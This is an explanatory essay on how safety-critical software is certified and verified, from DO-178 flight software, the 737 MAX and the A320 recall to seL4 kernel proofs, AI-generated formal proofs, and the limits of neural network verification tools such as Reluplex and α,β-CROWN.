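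Experience in service alone cannot supply the missing confidence. Rushby estimates in *Explaining Certification* that 100 million hours of A320 flights without a catastrophic failure support a failure rate of only about one per 100 million hours. In his 2011 paper, he thinks, based on known incidents, that recent flight software may fail about once in 10 million hours or more often, although nobody had attributed a crash to it. If so, DO-178B might leave a chance of about one in 10,000 that a level A program is imperfect, and extensive testing of the complete aircraft would provide the rest of the protection.

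### What the rules cost and deliver

A cost study published by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, cites industry figures showing that developers working under DO-178B produce 3 to 12 lines of code a day at level A and 25 to 64 at level D. At those rates, a 10,000-line program takes about 830 to 3,300 working days at level A and about 160 to 400 at level D. Level A, the strictest, therefore takes five to eight times as much work as level D, the least strict level with any objectives.

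These figures include more than the cost of certification, because a careful company would do some of the same work anyway. When no lives depend on the software, experienced teams write up to 16 lines of solid embedded code a day, which is close to the rate for level B. One industry estimate is that DO-178B raised certification costs by only 20–40%. Developers particularly dislike the coverage rule for level A. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports a survey in which many said the rule was difficult to meet and the cost exorbitant.

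The safety record is excellent. By 2014 more than 22,000 certified jets were in service, and according to Daniels, investigators had not blamed software failure for the loss of any aircraft carrying passengers. Software has also prevented crashes. Rushby credits computerised ground-proximity warnings with largely eliminating accidents in which disoriented pilots flew a sound aircraft into terrain. Such accidents had caused half of all aviation deaths. But the record counts only cases in which software broke its requirements, so it excludes the Warsaw crash, which destroyed the aircraft.

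It is also unclear how much DO-178 contributed to the record. Daniels found no public data on how many defects remain at each level and cites an analysis that found no significant difference between level A and level B code. He proposes checking an existing open-source program to each level in turn and comparing the number of defects found with the effort spent.

Rushby thinks the industry's habits may matter as much as the standard. Investigators look into every accident and publish the causes, a few experienced companies build most of the systems, and new generations of aircraft arrive only every 10 or 20 years. He doubts that one standard would suit medical devices as well, because they vary much more. A regulator who copied DO-178C into another industry would impose its costs there, but might not achieve the same safety record.

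### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a function called MCAS so that the plane would handle like earlier 737s. With the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS adjusted the tail to push the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large. Two sensors measured the angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, the sensor MCAS was using falsely reported a steep angle. MCAS pushed the nose down, as its specification required, and did so again after the pilots pulled it up. The two crashes killed 346 people.

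The software was predictable in the ordinary sense, since an engineer with the code and the false reading could have worked out its commands in advance. A reviewer checking the code against its requirements would have approved it, and a formal proof that it met them would have succeeded. The fault lay in the requirements, which let one bad sensor trigger the function, and in Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise an unwanted command and counter it within seconds.

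Predictable software protects people only if someone works out what it will do with false inputs as well as true ones, and checks what the crew can do about the result. Boeing fixed MCAS by changing its requirements. The software now compares both angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and cannot push harder than the pilots can counter by pulling back.

### The Airbus A320 recall

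On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark descended without a command. French investigators reported that the descent lasted several seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family*. On 28 November Airbus (2025) said its analysis of a recent event had shown that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the flight controls.

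The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency directive the same day. The action involved some 6,000 jets, more than half the global fleet, according to industry sources in Reuters' *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025). The Flying Engineer reports that a technical bulletin traced the problem to the ELAC, a computer that helps control pitch and roll. The remedy for about two-thirds of the jets was to revert to an earlier software version.

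Radiation can change a 0 in a computer's memory to a 1. Suppose the memory holds a command to move a control surface by 2 degrees, with the 2 stored in binary as 00010. If the first digit flips, the number becomes 10010, or 18, and the program moves the surface by 18 degrees even though it is running correctly.

Even a deterministic program is unpredictable when something outside it changes its state while it runs, because the code and the pilot's inputs no longer determine what the aircraft will do. A reviewer who checks the code's logic assumes that the memory returns whatever the program stored.

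Engineers can write software that tolerates such errors, for example by keeping several copies of a number or rejecting an implausible jump. An older version of the software served as a remedy, which suggests that the code affected how well the aircraft handled an error that began in the hardware. A regulator who wants predictable behaviour therefore has to ask for evidence about faults in memory and sensors as well as about the program.

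### Why neural networks do not fit

Manufacturers want to use machine learning for tasks that ordinary programming handles poorly. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, lists seeing in poor visibility and finding the best flight path as examples. The three work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company.

DO-178C depends on tracing requirements to code, and this tracing fails for a trained neural network. A requirement might be to find the runway in a camera image from three kilometres away. Engineers can break a conventional program's requirements down until each piece of code has one. They can easily trace the code that runs a neural network too, but the behaviour that matters is determined by the weights, and nobody can write a requirement that explains why a particular weight should be 0.382 and not 0.4.

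Coverage measurements lose most of their value for the same reason. Suppose a programmer writes the library's late-fee network as a loop that calculates one neuron at a time. Apart from checking whether any neurons remain, the program's only decision is whether a neuron's result is negative. A test at zero days late exercises both outcomes, because two neurons give positive results and one gives a negative one. That test alone achieves the coverage required for level A, but it doesn't show that the library would owe a borrower $2.11 after 4,000 days.

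The developer of a level A network also can't rely on testing alone, since that would again take billions of hours. Engineers avoid this problem with conventional software by arguing from its requirements and code that it is correct. For networks, proof can sometimes replace part of that argument, as researchers have shown for certain properties of a small collision-avoidance network, but someone must first state the property to be proved. Defining "runway" precisely for every possible camera image is much harder than defining a safe distance between two aircraft.

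### What regulators propose for machine learning

SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation electronics, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write a standard for machine learning. SAE will call it ARP6983 and EUROCAE ED-324. *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), part of the committee's early work, set out what a standard would need before aircraft could use machine learning in safety-critical systems.

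Many of the neural networks that manufacturers want to install can be fully deterministic once training ends. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of its half of the committee, is therefore misleading about them when it attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems. The difficulty is justifying what these networks do on inputs that nobody has tested.

The Air Current reports that the first version of the standard will cover only frozen models trained by supervised learning. Such models learn from examples labelled with the right answer and do not change after training. This excludes systems that continue to learn in flight. It also excludes reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, which the committee plans to cover in a separate document.

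EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning gives the clearest account of what could replace the missing link between requirements and a neural network's weights. Under its "learning assurance" process, the developer defines the conditions in which the network will operate, such as weather and distance, and shows that the training data represent them. The developer then tests the network on data kept out of training and checks that the version installed on the aircraft behaves like the one that passed. Ordinary software rules still apply to the code that runs the network.

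The concept paper also calls for explanations suited to different people. Engineers and accident investigators need enough information to find out why the system acted as it did, while pilots need explanations they can use during the flight. The paper covers AI that assists or works with people, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by September 2026 EASA was moving towards requirements for specific areas of aviation.

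The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety would introduce AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses, and would treat systems that stay fixed after training separately from those that keep learning. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to use and certify such systems.

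The joint standard is also late. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced that the committee had released a draft for comment in August 2025. In slides from that month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In early December 2026 the standard was still a draft, with a new target of 31 December, and EUROCAE did not expect to publish the supporting documents until June 2027. After publication, regulators must decide whether to accept the standard. The FAA did not accept DO-178C until July 2013, about a year and a half after it was published.

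Even an accepted standard would not make data equivalent to the evidence that level A now requires. Good results on a large test set can show that a network rarely fails in conditions like those in the set, which may be enough for a system that only advises a pilot who can catch its mistakes. For more dangerous functions, a manufacturer could put a conventional program around the network. Rushby describes how a simple monitor can check a more complex system and make the rest of the aircraft ignore it when it breaks a safety rule, so that the aircraft receives no command instead of a wrong one. This works when losing the function is safe and the monitor can detect the mistake. A monitor can easily reject a command to descend below a set height, but it can reject a wrongly identified runway in fog only if it has another way to locate the runway.

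## The seL4 kernel and proofs written by AI

Aircraft makers rely on tests and reviews to show that software meets its requirements. In 2009 a research team in Sydney went further by proving that the C code of seL4, an operating-system kernel, follows its specification on every input. seL4 is a microkernel, so it does only the work that needs full control of the machine, such as dividing up memory and passing messages between programs. File systems and most device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, while Linux has tens of millions of lines.

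### From specification to machine code

The team wrote the specification in Isabelle, a proof-checking system like Lean. The specification states what each kernel operation must achieve, but not how. For example, the 2009 version allowed the kernel to run any ready program next. A second, more detailed specification, derived from a working prototype, fixes the data structures and the order of the steps, including which ready program runs first. The C code is the third layer.

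A refinement proof shows that each layer does only what the layer above it allows. The proof for the C code first defines when the contents of memory match a state of the specification. For instance, a chain of records in memory might match a list of waiting programs. The proof then shows that if the two match before any kernel operation, they also match after it, so a kernel that starts in a matching state stays in one. An engineer who wants to know what the kernel may do can therefore read the specification instead of the C code.

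Computers run machine code, though, and a faulty compiler could introduce errors that a proof about the C code would not catch. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a later proof that the machine code correctly implements the C. They also proved that the kernel enforces access control and limits the flow of information, so one program cannot change or read another's data without permission. The seL4 project points out that correctness also rules out whole classes of common errors, such as writing past the end of a storage area. Not every property holds on every type of processor.

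### Twenty-five person-years

Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, says the original proof used 200,000 lines to cover 7,500 lines of C, or about 27 lines of proof per line of code. Designing, writing and proving the kernel took about 25 person-years. That is roughly one and a half lines of finished code per working day, compared with 3 to 12 for level A flight software. If a person-year costs $200,000, the kernel cost $5 million, or about $575 a line. Much of the effort went into research and tools that other projects could reuse, and the team estimated that a second, similar kernel would take about eight person-years. At the same cost per person-year, that is less than $200 a line.

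The proof exposed 144 faults in the C code that testing had missed. seL4 still ran about as fast as similar kernels without a proof. DARPA, the US defence research agency, later paid for a trial on an unmanned helicopter. Professional hackers started with control of one compartment of its computer but could not break out to disrupt the flight.

When developers change the kernel, they also have to extend the proof. In June 2026 Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the seL4 proofs, finished proving a version for machines, such as cars, that run critical and less critical tasks together. The work took years and so far covers only one family of processors. Until 2026, the proven guarantee against information leaks applied only if developers decided in advance how much processor time each group of programs would get for the whole life of the system. Proofcraft has since proved a version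 that can switch between several such schedules.

### What the proof takes for granted

The seL4 project lists the assumptions behind its proofs. The assembly code, the code that starts the machine and the instructions that control the hardware must be correct. The hardware must work as its makers describe. Devices that write directly to memory, bypassing the kernel, must write only where they should. A bit flipped by radiation, as Airbus suspected in the A320, would break the assumption that the hardware works as described.

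The proof that secrets do not leak also leaves out timing, as seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* acknowledges. Two programs may share a cache, a small store of recently used data. One program can fill the cache, wait for the other to run, and then time its own reads. The slow reads show which parts of the cache the other program used, and this can reveal a secret key even though no data passed between them. Researchers have built defences against this into seL4 and are trying to prove that they work. *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* (Liang, 2025) addresses one step, tracking which memory addresses the kernel touches.

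Finally, people have to trust that the specification describes what they want, and no proof checker can confirm that.

### A payment machine that returns all the money

Suppose the library installs a machine for paying late fees. It takes the amount a borrower owes and the amount paid, and works out the new balance and the change:

`balance = max(0, owed − paid)`
`change = max(0, paid − owed)`

The specification has three rules, for all amounts of zero or more:

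1. Neither the balance nor the change is negative.
2. The debt falls by exactly the money the machine keeps: `owed − balance = paid − change`.
3. Either the balance or the change is zero.

The proof has two cases. If the borrower pays at least what is owed, the balance is zero and the change is `paid − owed`, so both sides of rule 2 equal `owed`. If the borrower pays less, the change is zero and the balance is `owed − paid`, so both sides equal `paid`. Rules 1 and 3 hold in both cases.

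Now suppose that whoever wrote the specification forgot rule 3. The following program meets the other two:

`balance = owed`
`change = paid`

No value is negative, and both sides of rule 2 equal zero. A proof checker would accept this program, but the machine would return every payment and nobody could pay off a debt.

Even the full specification covers only amounts of zero or more. If a faulty coin sensor reports a payment of −$5 from someone who owes $4, the original program raises the debt to $9. The proof remains valid because it doesn't cover negative payments, just as a proof about MCAS would have remained valid when a faulty sensor gave it wrong readings.

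An assumption that nothing can satisfy is worse, because any claim can be proved from it. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes researchers asking an AI to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 45, which is 9 × 5. The AI declared x to be a whole number, and no whole-number power of 3 equals 5, so the translated claim was provable.

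### How AI changed the cost

*Vericoding* means having an AI write a program together with a proof that it meets a given specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) shows what language models could do a year before the latest results. The best model succeeded on 38.0% of 4,006 tasks in Lean. Models did much better on 782 tasks in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. In these tasks, the program already existed and the model had to complete its verification. For 96.8% of them, at least one model succeeded.

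By October 2026, AI was proving properties of software that people already used. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers automatically converted each test into a specification, and Claude then proved that the program would not fail on any input of up to 64 megabytes. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, including about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

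Most of those proofs establish much less than seL4's. Like the Linux verifier's checks, they leave open whether a program's answers are right.

A month later, Google DeepMind's work on the Signal messaging protocol covered more demanding properties. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved several security guarantees for the machine code of Signal's software library. One is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals a user's current keys still cannot read earlier messages. The proof has about 6.5 million lines and depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which state the guarantees and describe how the processor behaves. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proof covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole library.

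Schneier's *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026) reports that the project took four weeks. Human experts reviewed every specification, and AI agents picked out about 1% of the code for people to recheck. The researchers also tried the system on older versions of Signal with known flaws, and it identified the flaws and showed that those versions could not pass.

Individuals can now produce long proofs too. *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* (Traytel, 2026) describes asking Claude to prove a recent theorem from financial mathematics in Isabelle. Using one person's subscription, Claude wrote more than 100,000 lines in three weeks, half the length of the original seL4 proof. Traytel knew little about the subject and mostly told Claude to keep going. Proving a theorem is easier than verifying software in one respect, because the theorem was already stated precisely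 and Traytel didn't have to work out what a program was supposed to do.

### Proofs that few people could read

Proofs found with AI can be very long. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he had found with Claude, consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second without a break would take more than six months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released no ordinary paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

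Mathematicians and programmers confirmed the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within a day without reading it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes their checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have themselves been proven never to accept a false proof, provided that the usual foundations of mathematics are sound.

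Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* records that on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Six checkers accepted it in a five-hour run. Another edition, of 300,000 lines, is meant to be easier to read.

The first version of the Riemann proof was more than 200 times as long as the compact one, so lines of proof are a poor measure of work. Anthropic reports that Claude also wrote a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* puts the cost of the output at about $300,000 at list prices, or two cents a line. At $200,000 per person-year, seL4 cost $25 per line of proof. If the Fermat proof could shrink as much as the Riemann one, it would cost about $5 per line of the short version. That is still a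 large saving over seL4, but much smaller than the thousandfold saving calculated from the raw line counts.

Torres observes that the checks on the Riemann proof establish the result without explaining it. Similarly, users of a program with a proof of that length could be certain that it had the proven property, although nobody could tell them why. A regulator that wants predictability can accept such a proof, since its staff need only understand the statement that was proved and trust the checker. But mathematicians had agreed for generations on how to state the Riemann hypothesis, and most software has no comparable statement of what it should do.

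People also have to trust whatever runs beneath the proved code. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzz-testing a proved version of zlib, a widely used compression program, revealed a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs run on. Proofs about machine code leave fewer such layers to trust. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a complete Linux program as it runs on the most common type of PC processor, including the standard library code built into the program. AI models worked on the proof with guidance from experts.

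### Whether a regulator could require proof

A regulator could now make such a demand for small components and narrow properties without requiring decades of expert labour. Judging by the Signal proof, an inspector would have to read only the trusted part, which is about 0.4% as long as the proof. That part is still 26,000 lines, which is a lot to read for a product that receives frequent updates.

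A regulator could write some specifications once for all software. For example, the rule "never reads or writes memory outside its own area" means the same for a video player as for a web server. In other cases, a published standard already defines what the software should do. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the format's public standard. Where no standard exists, the developer would normally write the specification, and a developer who has to deliver a proof is tempted to leave out rules that are hard to prove.

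Independent review matters more when AI does this task. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification services, cite a study in which an AI agent wrote formal statements of graduate-level mathematics. Lean accepted 89.5% of them as well formed, but only 60.5% had the same meaning as the original. In another test, researchers asked Claude to specify how a particular database program keeps its copies in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the textbook version of the method, which passed every automatic check but had little to do with the program.

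Kernels, encryption code and programs that decode files are good candidates for mandatory proof, because they are fairly small and attackers often target them. A web browser or a hospital records system is much larger, and nobody has written down everything it should do. Developers can still protect part of such a system by running the system on a kernel like seL4, which stops a fault in one program from spreading to the others. They then need proofs only for the kernel and the few programs that matter most.

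Current rules require less than seL4's proof provides. Common Criteria, an international standard that governments use to certify secure products, has seven levels of assurance. The highest, EAL7, requires a formal model of the security policy and a formal description of the design, but it allows a less formal argument that the code follows the design. Under Common Criteria, government agencies or groups of customers can write the specification for a type of product, called a "protection profile". The vendor then writes a "security target" for its own product, which an independent laboratory assesses.

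The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most products with digital elements, and its main duties apply from December 2027. Manufacturers must assess the risks, sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, test them regularly and fix new flaws for a support period of normally at least five years. Hypervisors, which let several operating systems share one machine, need an outside assessment, as do operating systems whose makers don't follow an approved standard. The Act doesn't require a proof. Its ban covers only known vulnerabilities, whereas a proof would also rule out flaws that nobody has found yet.

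A rule requiring proof of memory safety for code that handles files from strangers would therefore add protection, though probably more against attackers, who look for rare inputs that testers never tried, than against the accidents Leveson studied, which came from bad requirements. The rule would need an emergency exception so that a company that discovers an attack under way could release a fix before finishing the proof.

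## The ACAS Xu network and the limits of neural network verification

The proof of seL4 relies on a programmer having written every line of its code for a reason. A neural network has weights instead of such code, but it is still a mathematical formula, and researchers can sometimes prove what it does for a whole range of inputs. The best-known case is a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision.

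ACAS Xu originally looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), the table was too large for existing aircraft computers, so engineers trained neural networks to imitate it. In simulations, the networks performed as well as the table.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied a version with 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft are at similar heights. Together the networks take up less than three megabytes. Each has 300 neurons and about 13,000 trained numbers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, the other aircraft's direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five options: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The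 system gives the advice with the lowest score.

Developers had already tested ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But distances, angles and speeds vary continuously, so there are always untested inputs between the tested ones.

### What Katz and colleagues proved

Their program, Reluplex, checked ten properties. The table shows six of them, with the total computing time for all the networks it settled.

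| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never "clear of conflict" if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching | 42 | Proved | 8 hours |
| "Strong right" if the intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| "Clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit if the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
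| Never a strong turn if the aircraft are far apart in height | 1 | No answer | – |
| After "weak left", only "weak left" again or "clear of conflict" if the aircraft are far apart in height | 1 | False | 11 hours |

For the last property, Reluplex found an encounter where the network's advice differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown this kind of discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

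A property can also fail because the specification is wrong. One property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may advise another even when the intruder is far away.

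The descriptions in the table also make the proofs sound broader than they are. In the formal version of the second property, the intruder must be 250 to 400 feet away, 11 to 23 degrees to the left, and flying within 0.3 degrees of the opposite direction. A regulator who accepted such a proof would need to check these limits as well as the summary.

The ten properties do not include a requirement that the two aircraft avoid colliding. Whether they collide depends on how they move after the network gives its advice, and Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with one that analyses this motion.

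### A worked example with two neurons

The ACAS Xu networks use the same kind of neuron as the library's late-fee network, called a ReLU. Each neuron calculates a sum. If the sum is negative, the neuron is "off" and outputs zero. Otherwise it is "on" and outputs the sum unchanged. Once we fix which neurons are on, the network does only linear arithmetic.

Take a network with two neurons and one input x, which can be anything from −1 to 1:

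`p = max(0, x)`
`r = max(0, x − 0.5)`
`t = p − 2r`

Suppose the specification requires that the output t never exceeds 0.6. The quickest check, interval bounds, finds a range for each neuron and combines the ranges. Here p lies between 0 and 1, and r between 0 and 0.5. These ranges allow p to be 1 while r is 0, which would make t equal 1, so this check cannot prove the specification.

But p and r can never have those values together. If p is 1, then x is 1 and r is 0.5. The Linux verifier rejects some safe programs for the same reason.

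Case-splitting avoids the mistake by treating each combination of on and off separately:

| Range of x | p | r | t | Largest t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | Off | Off | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 0.5 | On | Off | x | 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | On | On | 1 − x | 0.5 |

The fourth combination, with p off and r on, cannot occur because x would have to be both below 0 and above 0.5. The output therefore never exceeds 0.5, and the specification holds.

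Each further neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons could produce 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. Reluplex avoids checking most of them. It searches for an input that violates the property, using an extended form of the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. At first it treats the number going into a neuron and the number coming out as unrelated. It then repairs the neurons whose two numbers do not match, and splits a neuron into its on and off cases only after repairing it five times.

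The search also narrows the range of values that each neuron can receive. If the range no longer includes zero, the neuron is always on or always off and needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle all the others. Even so, the 110-hour proof in the table took 1.5 million splits.

### Why no known method is fast on every network

Rice's theorem does not rule out verifying these networks, because they always finish running. But Katz and colleagues prove that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. They prove this by turning any instance of 3-SAT, a notoriously hard puzzle, into a question about a network.

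The puzzle consists of yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". The question is whether any choice of values meets all the conditions. If 1 stands for yes and 0 for no, one neuron is enough to check the condition "a or b or c":

`y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c))`

The result y is 1 if any of the three variables is 1, and otherwise 0. For "not c", the network uses 1 − c. It then adds up the results for all n conditions, so it can output n only if the puzzle has a solution. Since a network's inputs can be fractions, the full proof adds neurons that keep them close to 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which no known method can do.

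This hardness result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that any particular network is hard to check. A network that steers a drone doesn't need to encode a difficult puzzle. Developers can choose a small network, or train one in a way that makes proofs easier. A regulator who required proof would be asking them to do this, even if it made the network less accurate.

It is also harder to document that a property holds than that it fails. A single input can show that a property fails, and anyone can run the network on that input, but the evidence that a property holds may be a list of millions of cases. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) shows that deciding whether a general rule holds for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. For problems of this kind, a counterexample is always easy to check, but nobody knows how to guarantee a short proof that none exists. A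 regulator who leaves the search for a proof to the developer may therefore receive one that is too long to check.

### Bound propagation with branch and bound

The best current verifiers start with better bounds than simple intervals. They enclose the bent graph of each neuron between two straight lines and carry these lines through the network, a method called bound propagation. In the two-neuron example, the following lines are valid for every x from −1 to 1:

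`p ≤ 0.5x + 0.5`
`r ≥ 0.25x − 0.125`

Substituting them into t = p − 2r gives

`t ≤ (0.5x + 0.5) − 2(0.25x − 0.125) = 0.75`

This is better than the interval bound of 1 because the lines preserve the fact that p and r depend on the same x. It is still above 0.6, so the verifier branches by splitting one neuron, here p, and calculates new bounds for each half. If x is at most 0, both neurons output zero and t is 0. If x is at least 0, then p equals x exactly, and the verifier can use a steeper line for r:

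`r ≥ 0.5x − 0.25`
`t ≤ x − 2(0.5x − 0.25) = 0.5`

Both halves are now below 0.6, so two cases are enough instead of the three that full case-splitting needed. In a large network, good bounds can settle a branch while hundreds of neurons remain unsplit. The calculations also run well on graphics processors, which can work on many branches at once.

### Results from the verification competitions

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and related problems are grouped into benchmarks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered, one of which withdrew, and that there were 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. The largest network had 138 million parameters. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which uses bound propagation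 with branch and bound.

It won again in 2026, against 12 other tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 24 regular and six extended benchmarks. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, including the five on which Reluplex had run out of time. For the property about distant, slow intruders, Reluplex had needed an average of 2.7 hours per network.

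The table shows how many problems the most successful tool solved in some of the 2026 benchmarks, by either proving the property or finding a violation.

| Benchmark | Trained numbers per network | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 36 of 45 |
| Photographs in 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
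| Photographs, large network | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Photographs, networks trained to be easier to verify | – | 38 of 60 |

On the traffic-sign benchmark, all 36 answers were violations, so no tool proved any property. A network's size alone does not determine how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the 138-million-parameter network, which covered changes to anywhere from one pixel to every pixel. The last benchmark was harder because it deliberately included problems that the same tool had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds.

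α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular benchmarks, or 94%. A manufacturer could not expect the same rate with its own network, because researchers chose these problems to compare tools, and participants voted on which benchmarks to include.

AI has also made verifiers easier to build. Two developers built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. It settled 3,108 problems.

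### Wrong verdicts and rounding errors

Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, a category that includes claiming a violation without a valid example. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 such answers, α,β-CROWN had one, and Vibecheck had none. Agate, a newcomer, had 955, many of them because a last-minute bug made its examples invalid.

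The organisers can expose a false proof only if they know of a counterexample or another tool finds one. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, a type of image network, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. Nobody produced a counterexample, but the designers had removed most of the images for which they could find one, so the benchmark is a poor test of whether ACT's proofs are right.

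A verifier that wrongly declares a network safe could put a dangerous system into use, which is a more serious error than wasting a developer's time on a violation that doesn't exist. A regulator would therefore want the verifier to output a proof that a small, separate checker can confirm, as Lean's checkers confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition, so it is not yet required.

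Even a correct proof may describe slightly different arithmetic from what the computer performs, because most verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, while computers round. For example, the common 32-bit format cannot store 100,000,001, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves it unchanged. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but doing the subtraction before adding 1 gives 1. Two chips that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore give different outputs for the same network.

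Reluplex also rounded its numbers, because exact fractions would have made it much slower. It measured its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and restored its equations when the error grew too large. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this increases confidence in the result but doesn't guarantee that it's correct.

The organisers of the 2026 competition tested each claimed violation by running the network with fixed software on a fixed type of machine. If the output came within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool that made the claim kept its points, but the organisers did not use the result to overrule another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues admit that no such rule can settle borderline cases for every machine.

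Developers can allow for rounding errors by proving a stricter limit than the specification requires. The two-neuron network's output stays at or below 0.5 when the limit is 0.6, so rounding would have to add 0.1 to break the specification. Someone must still show that rounding can't add that much, which is easy for two neurons but harder for a deep network. The French tool PyRAT accounts for rounding in its proofs when it runs on an ordinary processor.

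### The distance to language models

A small language model has about 7 billion weights, roughly 50 times as many as the largest network in the competition and half a million times as many as one ACAS Xu network. Language models also use the transformer design, which is harder to verify than plain ReLU layers. The vision-transformer benchmark uses networks cut down to two or three layers and at most 76,000 trained parameters, with one component replaced by a simpler one.

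*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests its method on a full language model, GPT-2, which has 124 million weights and was released by OpenAI in 2019. The method checks whether the model's most likely next word stays the same when the numbers that represent the input change by up to 0.002. It certified this for 20 of 50 samples.

The certificates are not strict proofs. The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor that the researchers chose by experiment. With a factor of 1.5, the method certified 54% of the samples, but some certificates were wrong. The researchers found no wrong certificates with a factor of 2.

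It is also unclear how useful such a certificate is to a user. Replacing one word with another usually changes its numbers by far more than 0.002, so the certificate doesn't cover a reworded question. It also covers only the next word, but a model runs hundreds of times to write a 500-word answer, adding each new word to the next input.

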